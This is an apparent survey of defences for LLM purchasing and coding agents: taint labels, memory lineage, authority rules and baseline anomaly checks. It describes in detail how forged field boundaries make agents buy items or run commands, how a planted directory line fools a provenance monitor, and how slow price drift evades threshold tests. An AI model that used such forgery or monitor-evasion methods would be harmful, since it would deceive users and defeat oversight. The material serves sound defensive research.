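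The layout mattered because agents that relay a message also pick up its label. With five working agents and four labelled calls, routing everything through a central coordinator spread the label to about 5 percentage points more of the calls than direct communication did. A ring added about 3 points. Using more agents reduced the spread, as did assigning the sensitive calls to particular agents. But the number of connections to monitor can grow quadratically with the number of agents, from 10 when five agents can all talk to each other to 190 when 20 can.

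Even direct links between only the agents that needed to communicate didn't prevent the spread. The firm's paying agent still has to receive a message about whether the reviews were good enough, and that message carries the reviews' label.

### Tracking which inputs mattered

The conservative rule treats every text in the context as an influence. Several newer methods try to find out which ones actually were.

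Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that reruns the model on a reduced context. A program estimates which messages influenced a response, discards the others and generates the response again. In the payment decision with three inputs, it might discard the reviews and rerun the model with only the request and the accounting entry. The new response gets the label T ⊔ T = T, which is justified because the reviews were not in the model's context. The method needs extra model calls, and Kim and colleagues consider the running time of such approaches a practical obstacle. It also can't remove an input that the decision depends on, such as a rating when the employee has set a minimum rating.

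*GIF* (2026) measures influence inside a single model call. It slightly changes the numerical representation of each passage in the input and records how much the output probabilities shift. If they barely shift, the passage contributes little information to the output. A designer could therefore assign each passage its own degree of influence instead of marking the whole prompt as untrusted.

*Sightline* (2026) defines label creep as the labels that the conservative rule adds from inputs that did not flow into a call. On an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Sightline removed 50.0% of these labels, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. Under a policy like FIDES's, none of 34 attack calls got through. That is encouraging, but a true failure rate of several per cent could easily produce no failures in 34 attempts.

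### NeuroTaint

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, track influence by meaning. Their system, NeuroTaint, reads an agent's log after a run and builds a graph of what the agent read, saved, retrieved and did. For each sensitive action, it looks for signs that an untrusted source contributed, starting with the cheapest test:

- a random code that NeuroTaint appended to the source turns up in the action
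- the two texts share a sequence at least 15% as long as the shorter text
- the two texts have similar meanings, according to a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them
- one part of a long source has a similar meaning to the action, even if the whole source doesn't

If none of these tests finds a match, NeuroTaint prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action had the source contained something neutral, such as "No relevant information found." This counterfactual test can detect influence even when the source and the action share no words. For example, a fake review claiming that a rival supplier has gone bankrupt could lead the agent to order from the attacker, even if the order repeats nothing from the review. NeuroTaint also saves its labels with the agent's memories, so it can connect a payment to a page the agent read days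 earlier.

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, untrusted data influences a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 92.1% and a false positive rate of 8%. FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases found, is 0.928, and FIDES's is 0.522.

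The comparison makes FIDES look worse than it is. FIDES is designed to block actions in advance, and it deliberately treats the presence of untrusted data as a reason to block them. In this test, it also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, and the failure looks more like an integration problem than a weakness in the labels. The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks built by other researchers.

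In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, paraphrasing or delayed reuse had weakened the similarity to the source. In the other three, the source changed what the agent did but left little evidence in the action. Most false alarms came from outputs that merely shared a topic with an untrusted page or repeated information the model could have produced without it.

An audit adds only about a quarter of a second per run, but it happens after the purchasing agent has transferred the €3,680.

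### MemLineage

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches a history to each memory entry and checks it before the agent acts. The entry records who wrote it, hashes of its source and of the context at the time, a trust level, and its parents (the earlier entries it may derive from). The writer signs the whole record, including the trust level, and a Merkle log stores a hash of it. When the agent searches its memory, the program drops entries that fail verification and wraps each remaining entry in a tag showing its trust level.

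The parent links form a derivation graph. Each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1. A second language model can instead score each parent, or a program can read the weights from the main model's attention values. Ouyang and Hou report no results for the attention method, which requires an open model.

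Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) through 1 (derived from trusted entries) and 2 (derived from untrusted ones) to 3 (external), so a higher number is less safe. A new entry $c$ takes the worst level among its strongly linked parents $p$:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p}\; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

The bracket equals 1 if the link's weight is above the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a note about the supplier has two parents, an accounting entry (level 0, weight 0.8) and an emailed invoice (level 3, weight 0.4). With a threshold of 0.30, both links count and the note gets level 3. With a threshold of 0.50, the invoice link no longer counts and the note gets level 0, even if its account number came from the invoice. Raising the threshold therefore lets more untrusted data pass as trusted.

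### Why the threshold has to be low

An attacker doesn't need the agent to act on a false invoice straight away. The agent may summarise the invoice, later summarise the summary, and so on, and a model that scores the links may become less confident each time. Ouyang and Hou represent this with a weight that starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% per step, so the link created at step $K$ has the weight

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

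| Step $K$ | Weight of the newest link | Above 0.30? | Above 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.22 | No | Yes |

The untrusted label reaches the last summary only if every link before it is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, the label narrowly survives the fourth step, at 0.31, and disappears at the fifth. The level drops straight from 3 in the fourth summary to 0 in the fifth, which then counts as fully trusted.

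Ouyang and Hou therefore recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of up to five steps. By the formula, any threshold below about 0.216 would work, but 0.10 is the highest value they tested below that limit. With a threshold of 0.10, the problem returns at step 8, where the weight falls from 0.106 to 0.074 and the summary would again count as trusted.

These weights come from a script, not from measurements of a real model, so actual scores could fall faster or not at all. A firm can preserve the label over any number of steps by giving every link a weight of 1. But this is the same as the conservative rule, so labels spread through memory as they do through a context.

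### The gate on sensitive actions

MemLineage lets the agent read a memory with a low trust level and use it to answer a question. It intervenes only when the agent tries to do something sensitive, such as sending money or running code. A program then finds the tagged memories mentioned in the call's parameters and checks their trust levels. It also applies rules for individual parameters. For example, the recipient of a payment may come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an item on an external to-do list.

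The gate has five possible responses:

- allow the action
- refuse it
- ask the user
- remove the untrusted memories from the context and let the agent try again
- replace the suspicious value with one from a trusted source and retry

With the last option, an agent that has picked up a false account number could still pay the supplier if the firm holds a trusted copy of the right one. In a scripted test of 13 legitimate actions whose context mixed trusted and untrusted data, a gate that evaluated the context as a whole allowed none. Rules for individual parameters allowed nine of the actions and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

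### How MemLineage performed

The main test uses a scripted harness with three kinds of attack on memory. Without a defence, all three succeed. Signatures alone stop only the attack whose entry has no valid signature. They fail when the malicious entry carries the agent's own signature, as it does when the agent has summarised an external page. MemLineage stops all three attacks and permits all four ordinary workflows in a companion test.

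An attack success rate of zero is weaker evidence here than it would be in a large trial, because each attack is a fixed sequence that always gives the same result, no language model takes part, and the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Every link also had a weight of 1, so the test didn't measure how well a model would score the links.

Ouyang and Hou then connected the gate to a real model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and ran six banking attacks from AgentDojo. In the default setting, only one attack succeeded against the undefended agent, and MemLineage prevented it. They also configured a deliberately vulnerable agent that treated workflow records in tool responses as trusted instructions. All six attacks succeeded against that agent without a defence, and none did with MemLineage. This result shows that the gate works when a model obeys planted text, but it greatly overstates the benefit for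 a model that already resists most such attacks.

Blocking an attack didn't always let the agent complete the user's task. With the vulnerable agent, refusing the malicious payment left utility at 2 of 6, the same as with no defence, while replacing the false values raised it to 4 of 6. For the default setting, the paper reports 5 of 6 with replacement but gives two different figures for refusal alone, 4 of 6 and 2 of 6. The trusted values came from the benchmark's correct answers, but a firm would need a reliable source for them.

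A separate experiment was closer to ordinary use. The agent summarised an external document in one session and used only the summary in another. GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 undefended trials (25%) and in none with MemLineage. Because there were so few trials, the 95% interval for the attack success rate with MemLineage reaches 16%.

MemLineage's designers also found three ways around it that work under its default settings. First, the agent can write a summary without recording the external parent, as it would if it read the document through a route that MemLineage doesn't log. Second, an attacker can get the external parent's weight below the threshold while trusted parents keep high weights. Third, the attacker can wait for enough summaries, as in the five-step chain. In all three cases, no recorded link to an untrusted parent counts, so the formula marks the entry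 as trusted.

Stricter settings block all three. They block sensitive actions based on a memory without parents, count every recorded link to an untrusted parent and lower the threshold for long chains. The first change also blocks one of the four ordinary workflows, the one in which the user saves a direct instruction to send an email and the agent carries it out later.

### A rule without weights

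Xu and colleagues' system, PPMF, uses no thresholds. A statement in a summary can have no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. If it isn't clear which sources support the statement, the program uses the lowest authority among all the candidates. An account number from an emailed invoice is therefore still treated as external however many times it is summarized. The text of the summary doesn't affect a statement's authority, because the program takes authority only from records that the platform keeps.

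The authority an action needs depends on how much harm it could do. Reading requires only an external source, while purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require a confirmation recorded by the user interface. This gate blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the tests. With a filter for malicious content instead, 51.8% of attacks succeeded on one set of scenarios based on agent logs. The gate's result depends on correct platform records. Every legitimate high-risk action in the main tests already had the required confirmation, so those tests don't measure how often the system would interrupt a real user.

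The purchasing agent would have to ask the employee to confirm the supplier's account number before paying. Once the employee confirms it, the number has the employee's authority, even if the employee didn't check it against anything. Xu and colleagues leave it to other defences to stop attacks that trick a real user into confirming.

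## Who wrote which part of a tool response, and what each source may establish

A single tool response often contains text by several authors. When the purchasing agent fetches the desk chair's reviews, the response also includes the marketplace's own data and the supplier's product tags, which are short keywords such as "ergonomic". The model receives all of this as one block of text, usually with no indication of who controls which part.

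| Part of the response | Who writes it | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | Marketplace | The average of the posted ratings | That the reviewers were honest |
| Account name | Marketplace | Which account posted a review | That the account's owner bought the chair |
| Product tags | Supplier | What the supplier claims about its own chair | The chair's rating, or facts about other suppliers |
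| Review text | Anyone with an account | One person's stated opinion | The average rating, or the supplier's bank details |

The last two columns describe authority, meaning which kinds of fact a source is entitled to establish. A provenance record or taint label that covers the whole response can't show that its parts come from sources with different authority.

An attacker can exploit a tool response that mixes text from several authors in two ways. The attacker can forge authorship, for example by writing a review that the model reads as a statement by the marketplace. The attacker can also make a claim they have no authority to make, as when a supplier puts a rating among its own tags. Forgery can work even if the provenance record is correct, because the model may still attribute text to the wrong author.

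### How forged authorship works

Choi and colleagues, who named this kind of forgery "agent data injection" in a July 2026 study, divide a tool response into trusted and untrusted data. Trusted data is whatever the tool or the agent's own program generates, such as an email's sender, the number of a button on a page or the name of the tool that ran. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can write, such as the email's body.

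Only punctuation and layout separate the parts of a tool response that come from different sources. Many tools return JSON, a text format that uses quotation marks, colons and braces to show where each field begins and ends. A parser, a program that follows the format's rules strictly, always finds the same boundaries, but a language model has to estimate them. If the body of an email contains text that resembles the start of another email, a parser still finds one email, while the model may interpret it as two and treat the sender's name on the false one as genuine.

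Choi and colleagues express this in a formula. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, which the attacker can add only to the untrusted part. The attack succeeds when

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T,\; D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A,\; D_U))$$

In words, the model responds almost as it would if the attacker's text had been part of the trusted data.

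The only error here is in the model's reading of the saved email. The email is genuine and its sender field names the real sender, so hashes and signatures don't help.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on six commercial or public agents. A false product review led three browser agents (Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser) to press "Buy Now" when the user had only asked for a summary of the reviews. Three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) mistook a stranger's GitHub comment for a recommendation by the project's maintainer and ran the command in it. They also accepted a record of a code check that never took place, then added malicious code to a project.

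The false code check is probably the most worrying of these for a purchasing agent. If an attacker can fake a tool call and its response, the agent may act as if it had already compared prices or confirmed a bank account.

### Success rates on six models

Choi and colleagues wrote 157 test cases to measure how easily models misread field boundaries, based on calendars, shared files, emails, GitHub discussions, paper reviews and web pages. The models had to extract a value, such as the first comment's author, or count or total something across the response. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's data.

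The success rate on JSON ranged from 31.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate on web page data ranged from 33.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sixth model, was between the extremes on both. The web page figures come from a small part of the test set, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

The false punctuation could work even when it was inaccurate. On GPT-5.2, variants that used the wrong marks succeeded in 35.8% to 43.3% of JSON cases, although a parser would treat all of them as ordinary text. The completeness of the false record mattered more. Across the six models, fragments that didn't form a whole record succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0% of cases.

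### Results in defended agents

Choi and colleagues then tested complete agents, all using GPT-5.2, on 96 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. They compared the benchmark's 935 existing attacks with planted instructions against 108 new attacks with forged data. Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time with any defence, and only 0.2% of the time with no added defence, so most of the resistance seems to come from the model's own training. Forged data did far better:

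| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that compares actions with the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT, which plans before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, separating plan and data but without policies | 25.0% |
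| CaMeL with labels and policies | 23.1% |
| Progent, rules for permitted calls and arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

The instruction filter detected none of the 108 forgeries. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 cases for human review but identified the forged data as the cause in only one. Its explanations for the other 13 would have directed the reviewer to the wrong cause.

CaMeL's results show that its defence depends on keeping labels attached to values. Its isolated model misread the forged boundaries and passed the wrong value to the plan. In normal mode, a bug dropped the taint label when that model extracted a value from a response, so the policies let the value through. Strict mode, which also tracks the conditions under which a step runs, blocked all 108 attacks, but its benign utility was 36.5%, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. A firm might accept that loss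 for bank transfers, but not for an agent that mostly reads catalogues.

### Why user approval failed

The attacks worked even though most of the agents asked the user before doing anything risky. Claude in Chrome asked to click an element without saying which one or why. A user who had asked for a summary of reviews would naturally assume that the click would load more reviews.

The coding agents gave more information. They displayed the command with the model's explanation that the maintainer had recommended it, but this explanation came from a misreading. The developer could discover the error only by opening the discussion outside the agent, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

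Programs could write better approval messages without relying on the model. A browser agent keeps an internal list that links each number to a real button, so its program can display "Buy Now" even if the model misidentifies the button as "Read More". A coding agent's program can take a comment's author from the parsed response. These messages would reveal the two forgeries to a user who reads them.

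Users may get fewer chances to read them. By mid-August 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Auto mode asks for approval less often.

### Random identifiers and stripped punctuation

The "Buy Now" attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent. The vulnerable agents number page elements in order, so an attacker can work out a button's number in advance. Atlas gives each element a random identifier when it reads the page, so an attacker who writes a review beforehand can't know which identifier to include.

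Choi and colleagues tested the same idea on both formats by adding six random characters to JSON field names and using random identifiers for web page elements. As an alternative, they stripped all untrusted text of punctuation that could resemble a field boundary. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six models.

| | JSON: attacks that succeeded | JSON: correct answers without attack | Web page: attacks that succeeded | Web page: correct answers without attack |
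|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Random identifiers, not guessed | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 0% | 97.8–100% |
| Random identifiers, guessed correctly | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 60.0–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Punctuation stripped | 0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% | 0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

With random identifiers, four of the six models answered ordinary JSON questions about as well as before, and the two Claude models lost 5 to 7 points. Stripping punctuation did much more damage, because genuine emails and comments contain web addresses, file paths and other text that stops working without it.

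In the complete agents, random field names were less effective than these figures suggest. They lowered the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7% and benign utility from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a transaction history that the agent had to total. The model included the item even though its field names lacked the right random characters. The same could happen when an agent counts five-star reviews.

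Two measures can reduce this problem, though neither is complete. The program can count the reviews itself from the parsed response, since a parser treats text inside a review as part of that review. It can also extract single values, such as the rating, and compare them with the employee's minimum of 4 without using the model. But somebody has to write this code for every tool and every kind of question, and plain text has no field names to randomise.

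### What vendors have changed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack was valid, but Choi told The Hacker News in July 2026 that his team had not been informed of any fix, shipped or planned. The Hacker News also reported no known use of the attack outside research. In *Agent Data Injection*, a blog post from the same month, Choi reports that the false review still worked on Claude's browser agent with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Better models alone may therefore not solve the problem.

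It isn't clear whether any of the three has fixed it since. Anthropic and Google patched flaws in how their coding agents decide what to trust, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), but those patches addressed different attacks.

GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, had a related flaw in its built-in browser. A web page could supply the address that the program displayed, and the program checked only that the text looked like an address. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that a test page displayed GitHub's login address this way. Copilot's developers have since fixed the flaw. Because the origin record was false, a model that read every field correctly would still have had the wrong address. The program should take the address from its own connection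 rather than from the page.

### Forging a monitor's provenance check

A monitor that contains no language model can make the same kind of mistake. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through a program that checks an agent's log against formal rules. One rule flagged a bank transfer if the recipient's account had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data the agent had read. The idea is sensible, since an account number that appears only in an email is suspicious.

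On runs with GPT-4o, the rule flagged 70.0% of successful banking attacks and 24.0% of ordinary runs. A cruder rule, which flagged every kind of financial action, caught 79.2% of the attacks but also 44.0% of ordinary runs. There were only 25 ordinary runs, so these false positive rates are rough.

Kekatos and colleagues then added one line to the material the agent had read, formatted like a directory entry and naming the attacker's account. This made the monitor treat the account as known in 94.0% of the 403 attack runs it had flagged. With a similar rule for email recipients, the added line worked in 99.0% of 203 runs, but it never worked when it mentioned the recipient in ordinary prose. The monitor relied on the layout of the text and did not check where it came from.

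Accepting account numbers only from tool responses does not keep out the planted line, because that line is already in a tool response or in something with the same format. The email rule already had this restriction, and the added line still defeated it 99.0% of the time.

Call-and-answer matching was the remedy that worked. The monitor accepts a value only if it comes from the answer to a lookup the agent made, so it rejects a planted line even if the line closely resembles a real answer. This reduced the planted line's success rate to 0% for both rules and changed no results on the original attacks or the ordinary runs.

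The weak and improved rules gave different results only when someone attacked the monitor itself. A firm that tests its checks only on ordinary logs and known attacks on the agent could therefore choose the weak rule without noticing.

The purchasing agent's provenance records already include a number for each request, so its program could use those numbers to match answers to calls. The program would accept the supplier's account number from the answer to a lookup in the accounting system. It would reject a line in an emailed invoice that looked like an accounting entry, because that line came from the answer to a different call. Like the provenance records, the list of calls has to come from the program, not the model.

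Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still defeat the rule by forging the lookup call or compromising the tool that answers it. Their evidence comes from replayed logs, so no agent or attacker could adapt.

A real answer can also mislead the monitor. The banking rule accepts anyone who has sent the firm money, so an attacker could probably pass the check by first making a small payment to the firm. The lookup would then return a real transaction list that includes the attacker's account. The bank's list is authoritative about which accounts have paid the firm, but it doesn't show which account belongs to the chair supplier.

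### Claims beyond a source's authority

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) uses a restaurant order to explain what happens when a source makes a claim beyond its authority. A user asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform returns a list in which Honest Bowl has a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles has 3.9. Each restaurant writes its own tags.

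If Attacker Noodles used its tags to tell the agent to ignore the other restaurants, a guardrail (here, a second model that reviews each action before the agent carries it out) would detect that the instruction came from the tags and block the purchase. Instead, Attacker Noodles uses its tags to claim that the platform has updated the restaurant's rating to 4.9. The agent accepts the claim and orders from Attacker Noodles. The guardrail approves the purchase because the user asked for the highest-rated restaurant and 4.9 is higher than 4.5.

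Attacker Noodles did write the tags, and the agent may know that. But the restaurant uses them to claim a platform rating, which it has no authority to establish. Kariyappa and colleagues call this provenance overreach. The claim is a violation even if it is true, so a check can reject it without finding out the real rating.

Controls on an agent's actions don't address this problem well. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that an agent also needs what they call judgment integrity. Suppose $J(q,d)$ is the agent's decision for a request $q$ and outside data $d$. An attacker changes the data by $\delta$, where $\delta$ doesn't affect the correct answer, like flattery in a paper that an agent is reviewing. The decision should then stay the same:

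$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

Qu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and Progent don't enforce this, because an agent that has misjudged a product can still make a permitted call. Testing the formula requires knowing the correct answer, so it is more useful for designing benchmarks than for checking a live purchase. PIPES instead checks whether a given author is entitled to make a given kind of claim, which is easier to determine.

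### How PIPES screens a response

PIPES runs after a tool returns its response and before the agent's model reads it. It screens the response in four steps.

1. A program divides the response into units. In structured data a unit is a field, such as the tags. In open-ended material it is everything from one source, such as a complete email or review.
2. The program attaches what it knows about each unit, namely who controls it and what it should contain.
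3. A language model, called the assessor, reads the units and lists any that break the rules.
4. The program removes those units, adds a warning, blocks the response or asks a person, depending on how the firm has set it up.

For structured data, the information in step 2 comes from a field contract. A contract for the desk chair's tags might record that the supplier writes them, and that they may describe the chair but may not state ratings, marketplace policies or facts about other suppliers. Ordinary code checks numbers, yes-or-no values and fixed lists of options, and the assessor then uses these as trusted reference values. In the restaurant example, the platform's own ratings of 4.5 and 3.9 are reference values, so the assessor judges only free text such as names, descriptions and tags.

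Kariyappa and colleagues expect tool developers to publish these contracts along with the response format. Hardly any tool has one today, so they wrote the contracts themselves from documentation and up to ten ordinary values per field, then froze them before testing. Errors in a contract can be serious. If one wrongly names the marketplace as the writer of the tags, the assessor could accept a rating that appears in them.

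A field contract is of little use for an email, because a legitimate email can be about almost anything. PIPES instead derives its expectations from the task. Suppose the agent opens an inbox to get a GitHub login code. The preceding steps show that it needs a code and that the code should come from GitHub, so an email from another sender offering a different code fails both expectations. The assessor receives at most 12 messages of the agent's recent history. It gets the sender's identity from the program, not from the email's text, and PIPES relies on an authenticated sender where the mail system provides one.

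PIPES also ranks sources, but only to settle conflicts. Text from a low-ranked source isn't a violation in itself, so a stranger's review can stay. If a reviewer writes that the chair's average rating is 4.8 but the marketplace's rating field shows 4.3, the assessor should flag the review for contradicting a higher-ranked source about the same fact. A one-star review doesn't contradict the average, so it should pass.

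In the experiments, the program removed any unit that broke a rule, even if most of it was acceptable. Kariyappa and colleagues chose not to rewrite units because a rewritten text might include something the source never said. The purchasing agent could therefore lose useful information. For example, if an honest reviewer misquotes the average rating and then reports that the chair broke after a week, the agent could lose the report about the chair.

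### How PIPES performed

The tests used two benchmarks, VitaBench and AgentDyn. VitaBench simulates deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings, and AgentDyn covers shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. In each attack, the attacker controlled one field or unit and tried to make the agent take a particular wrong action.

The attacker was a language model that adapted to the defence. It had ten attempts at each attack, and after every failure it received the agent's reasoning, the defence's reasoning and verdict, and the field contract if there was one. Few real attackers would have this much information. An attack counted as successful if any of the ten attempts worked, which makes the test considerably stricter than one that replays a fixed list of attacks.

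The table compares PIPES, the guardrail on actions, PromptArmor, DRIFT and no defence. PromptArmor removes text that a model identifies as planted instructions. DRIFT does something similar and also checks actions against a plan. The figures are unweighted means over the six test settings, calculated from the published results for each setting.

| Defence | Gemma 4 31B: attacks that succeeded | Gemma 4 31B: benign utility | GPT-5.6 Luna: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.6 Luna: benign utility |
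|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Guardrail on actions | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

PIPES had the lowest average success rate with both models, and it didn't reduce average utility. The guardrail and DRIFT both reduced it, mostly on AgentDyn's shopping and GitHub tasks. The small rise in utility with PIPES is probably due to chance, since AgentDyn has 20 ordinary tasks per setting and one extra completed task adds 5 points. The largest loss in any setting was also 5 points.

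There were only 195 attacks, between 20 and 69 per setting. Four succeeded against PIPES with Gemma and three with GPT-5.6 Luna. In several settings none of the 20 attacks succeeded, but a true success rate above 10% could easily produce that result. The same Gemma model was also used as the attacker and the assessor. A more capable attacker might find more attacks that work, particularly against GPT-5.6 Luna, which resisted most of the attacks without help.

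Kariyappa and colleagues chose the VitaBench attacks, which make up 135 of the 195, in a way that also favours PIPES. They discarded any attack that could have achieved its goal with an ordinary, permitted value in the field. This makes sense for a study of overreach, because the remaining attacks must exceed the field's authority to succeed. But it also removes the attacks that PIPES is least able to stop, so 2.3% isn't an estimate of how often false data in general would get through.

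Most of the benefit seems to come from the content rules. For structured fields, the assessor flagged attacks almost entirely because the text didn't belong in that field. For emails and other open-ended material, attacks more often broke both the content rule and the source ranking. They rarely broke the ranking alone, which suggests a firm could start with simple contracts and add a ranking later.

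PIPES might also be vulnerable to forged authorship, because its assessor is a language model that reads the raw response when the data is structured. An attacker who makes a tag look like the platform's rating field could mislead the assessor as well as the agent. The adaptive attacker could have tried this in its ten attempts, but Kariyappa and colleagues didn't test Choi's attack separately. They also leave attacks through several fields at once, and attacks on the authenticated sender or the tool, to future work.

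### False claims within a source's authority

Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that PIPES does not check facts. A false value can pass if it is the kind of thing the field should contain, comes from the expected source and doesn't contradict a higher-ranked source.

The chair supplier is allowed to describe its own product, so it can label a plywood chair "solid oak" without breaking the contract. To detect the false label, the agent has to compare the claim with other sources or with what is normal for similar products.

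## Comparing incoming data with a baseline

To check the "solid oak" label, the purchasing agent could look up how the supplier described the chair last year, how other shops describe it, or what oak chairs usually weigh. Each comparison needs a baseline, which is a description of normal data. An anomaly is data that differs from the baseline by more than expected.

A value far from the baseline can still be accurate. Suppose a fire at a large factory pushes the market price of comparable chairs from €95 to €140 overnight. The price feed would then correctly report a figure far outside its usual range, and an agent that rejected it would be relying on an outdated price.

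Tampered data can also look normal. Suppose the true market price has fallen to €90 and an attacker changes the feed's response to €94. The feed often moves that much in a week, so €94 isn't an anomaly. But the false price makes the supplier's €92 chair look cheaper than the market when it is more expensive, so the agent buys 40 of them.

A comparison with past prices would flag the true price of €140 and pass the false €94, so a flag is only a reason to investigate. Hatami and colleagues argue that in safety-critical systems a detector shouldn't make the decision alone, because of noise, time limits and the consequences of false alarms.

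### Where the expected value comes from

| Source of the expected value | Example | Tampering it can reveal | Tampering it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | A rating must be between 1 and 5 | A rating of 49 | A rating of 4.3 instead of 2.9 |
| The source's own history | The feed's prices over the past 30 days | A sudden jump | A small or gradual change |
| Other sources | Prices from two other data companies | A change at one company | A change at a company that the others copy |
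| The same source, fetched another way | The catalogue page, opened from a home connection | A special price shown only to agents | The same false price shown to everyone |

Format and range rules are the easiest checks to run, since ordinary code can apply them without historical data. They mostly catch faults and careless attacks, because an attacker can easily choose a value within the permitted range.

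### The threshold test

The simplest statistical test flags a value when its distance from the expected value exceeds a threshold:

$$|x - \mu| > k\sigma$$

Here $x$ is the new value, $\mu$ is the mean of past values, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), and $k$ is the number of standard deviations the firm tolerates.

Suppose the price of a better chair has averaged €100 with a standard deviation of €4, and the firm sets $k$ to 3. The threshold is then €12, so the test passes any price from €88 to €112. It would flag a false price of €140 but miss one of €110. Setting $k$ to 2 would catch the €110 price as well, but it would also flag more genuine prices.

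An attacker who raises the reported price slowly can push it well above €112. Firms often calculate the mean and standard deviation from a rolling window, such as the previous 30 days, so that the test adapts to inflation. If an attacker adds €0.50 a day to the reported price, on top of its ordinary variation, the false prices enter the window and raise the mean. They also increase the standard deviation, because rising prices are more spread out over a month than stable ones. The table gives the average effect.

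| Day | False price | 30-day mean | Standard deviation | Deviation from the mean, in standard deviations | Highest price that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100 | €100.00 | €4.0 | 0 | €112 |
| 10 | €105 | €100.75 | €4.2 | 1.0 | €113 |
| 20 | €110 | €103.17 | €5.2 | 1.3 | €119 |
| 30 | €115 | €107.25 | €5.9 | 1.3 | €125 |
| 60 | €130 | €122.25 | €5.9 | 1.3 | €140 |

The false price reaches €130 in 60 days, and its expected deviation stays below 1.5 standard deviations. By then, even a sudden jump to €139 would pass the check. Random variation could still push a single day's price over the limit of three standard deviations, but an attacker who sets the exact price can leave it out. The deviation then levels off at about 1.8 standard deviations.

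A fixed baseline, which keeps the original mean and standard deviation, would catch this attack on day 25, when the false price crosses the €112 limit. But it would also flag real inflation, so somebody would have to decide whether the rise was genuine before updating the baseline.

### False readings that fit together

Checking several related readings against each other seems harder to fool than checking one against its past. Power-grid operators have long done this. Their control centres use more meters than they strictly need, so that a faulty reading will conflict with the others. The relationship is

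$$z = Hx + e$$

where $x$ lists the $n$ unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, $z$ lists the $m$ meter readings, and $e$ contains the small errors that every meter makes. The matrix $H$ converts a state into the readings it should produce. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine $H$.

The control centre finds the state $\hat{x}$ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$, the overall size of the difference between the actual readings and those expected from $\hat{x}$. A residual above a threshold $\tau$ triggers an alarm. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, the operator can choose $\tau$ to give any desired false alarm rate.

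Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can change the estimate without changing the residual. Suppose the attacker adds false data $a$ to the readings and chooses it so that $a = Hc$, where $c$ is any error the attacker wants in the estimated state. The false data is exactly what the meters would show if the state really had changed by $c$, so the best-fitting state becomes $\hat{x} + c$. The new residual is

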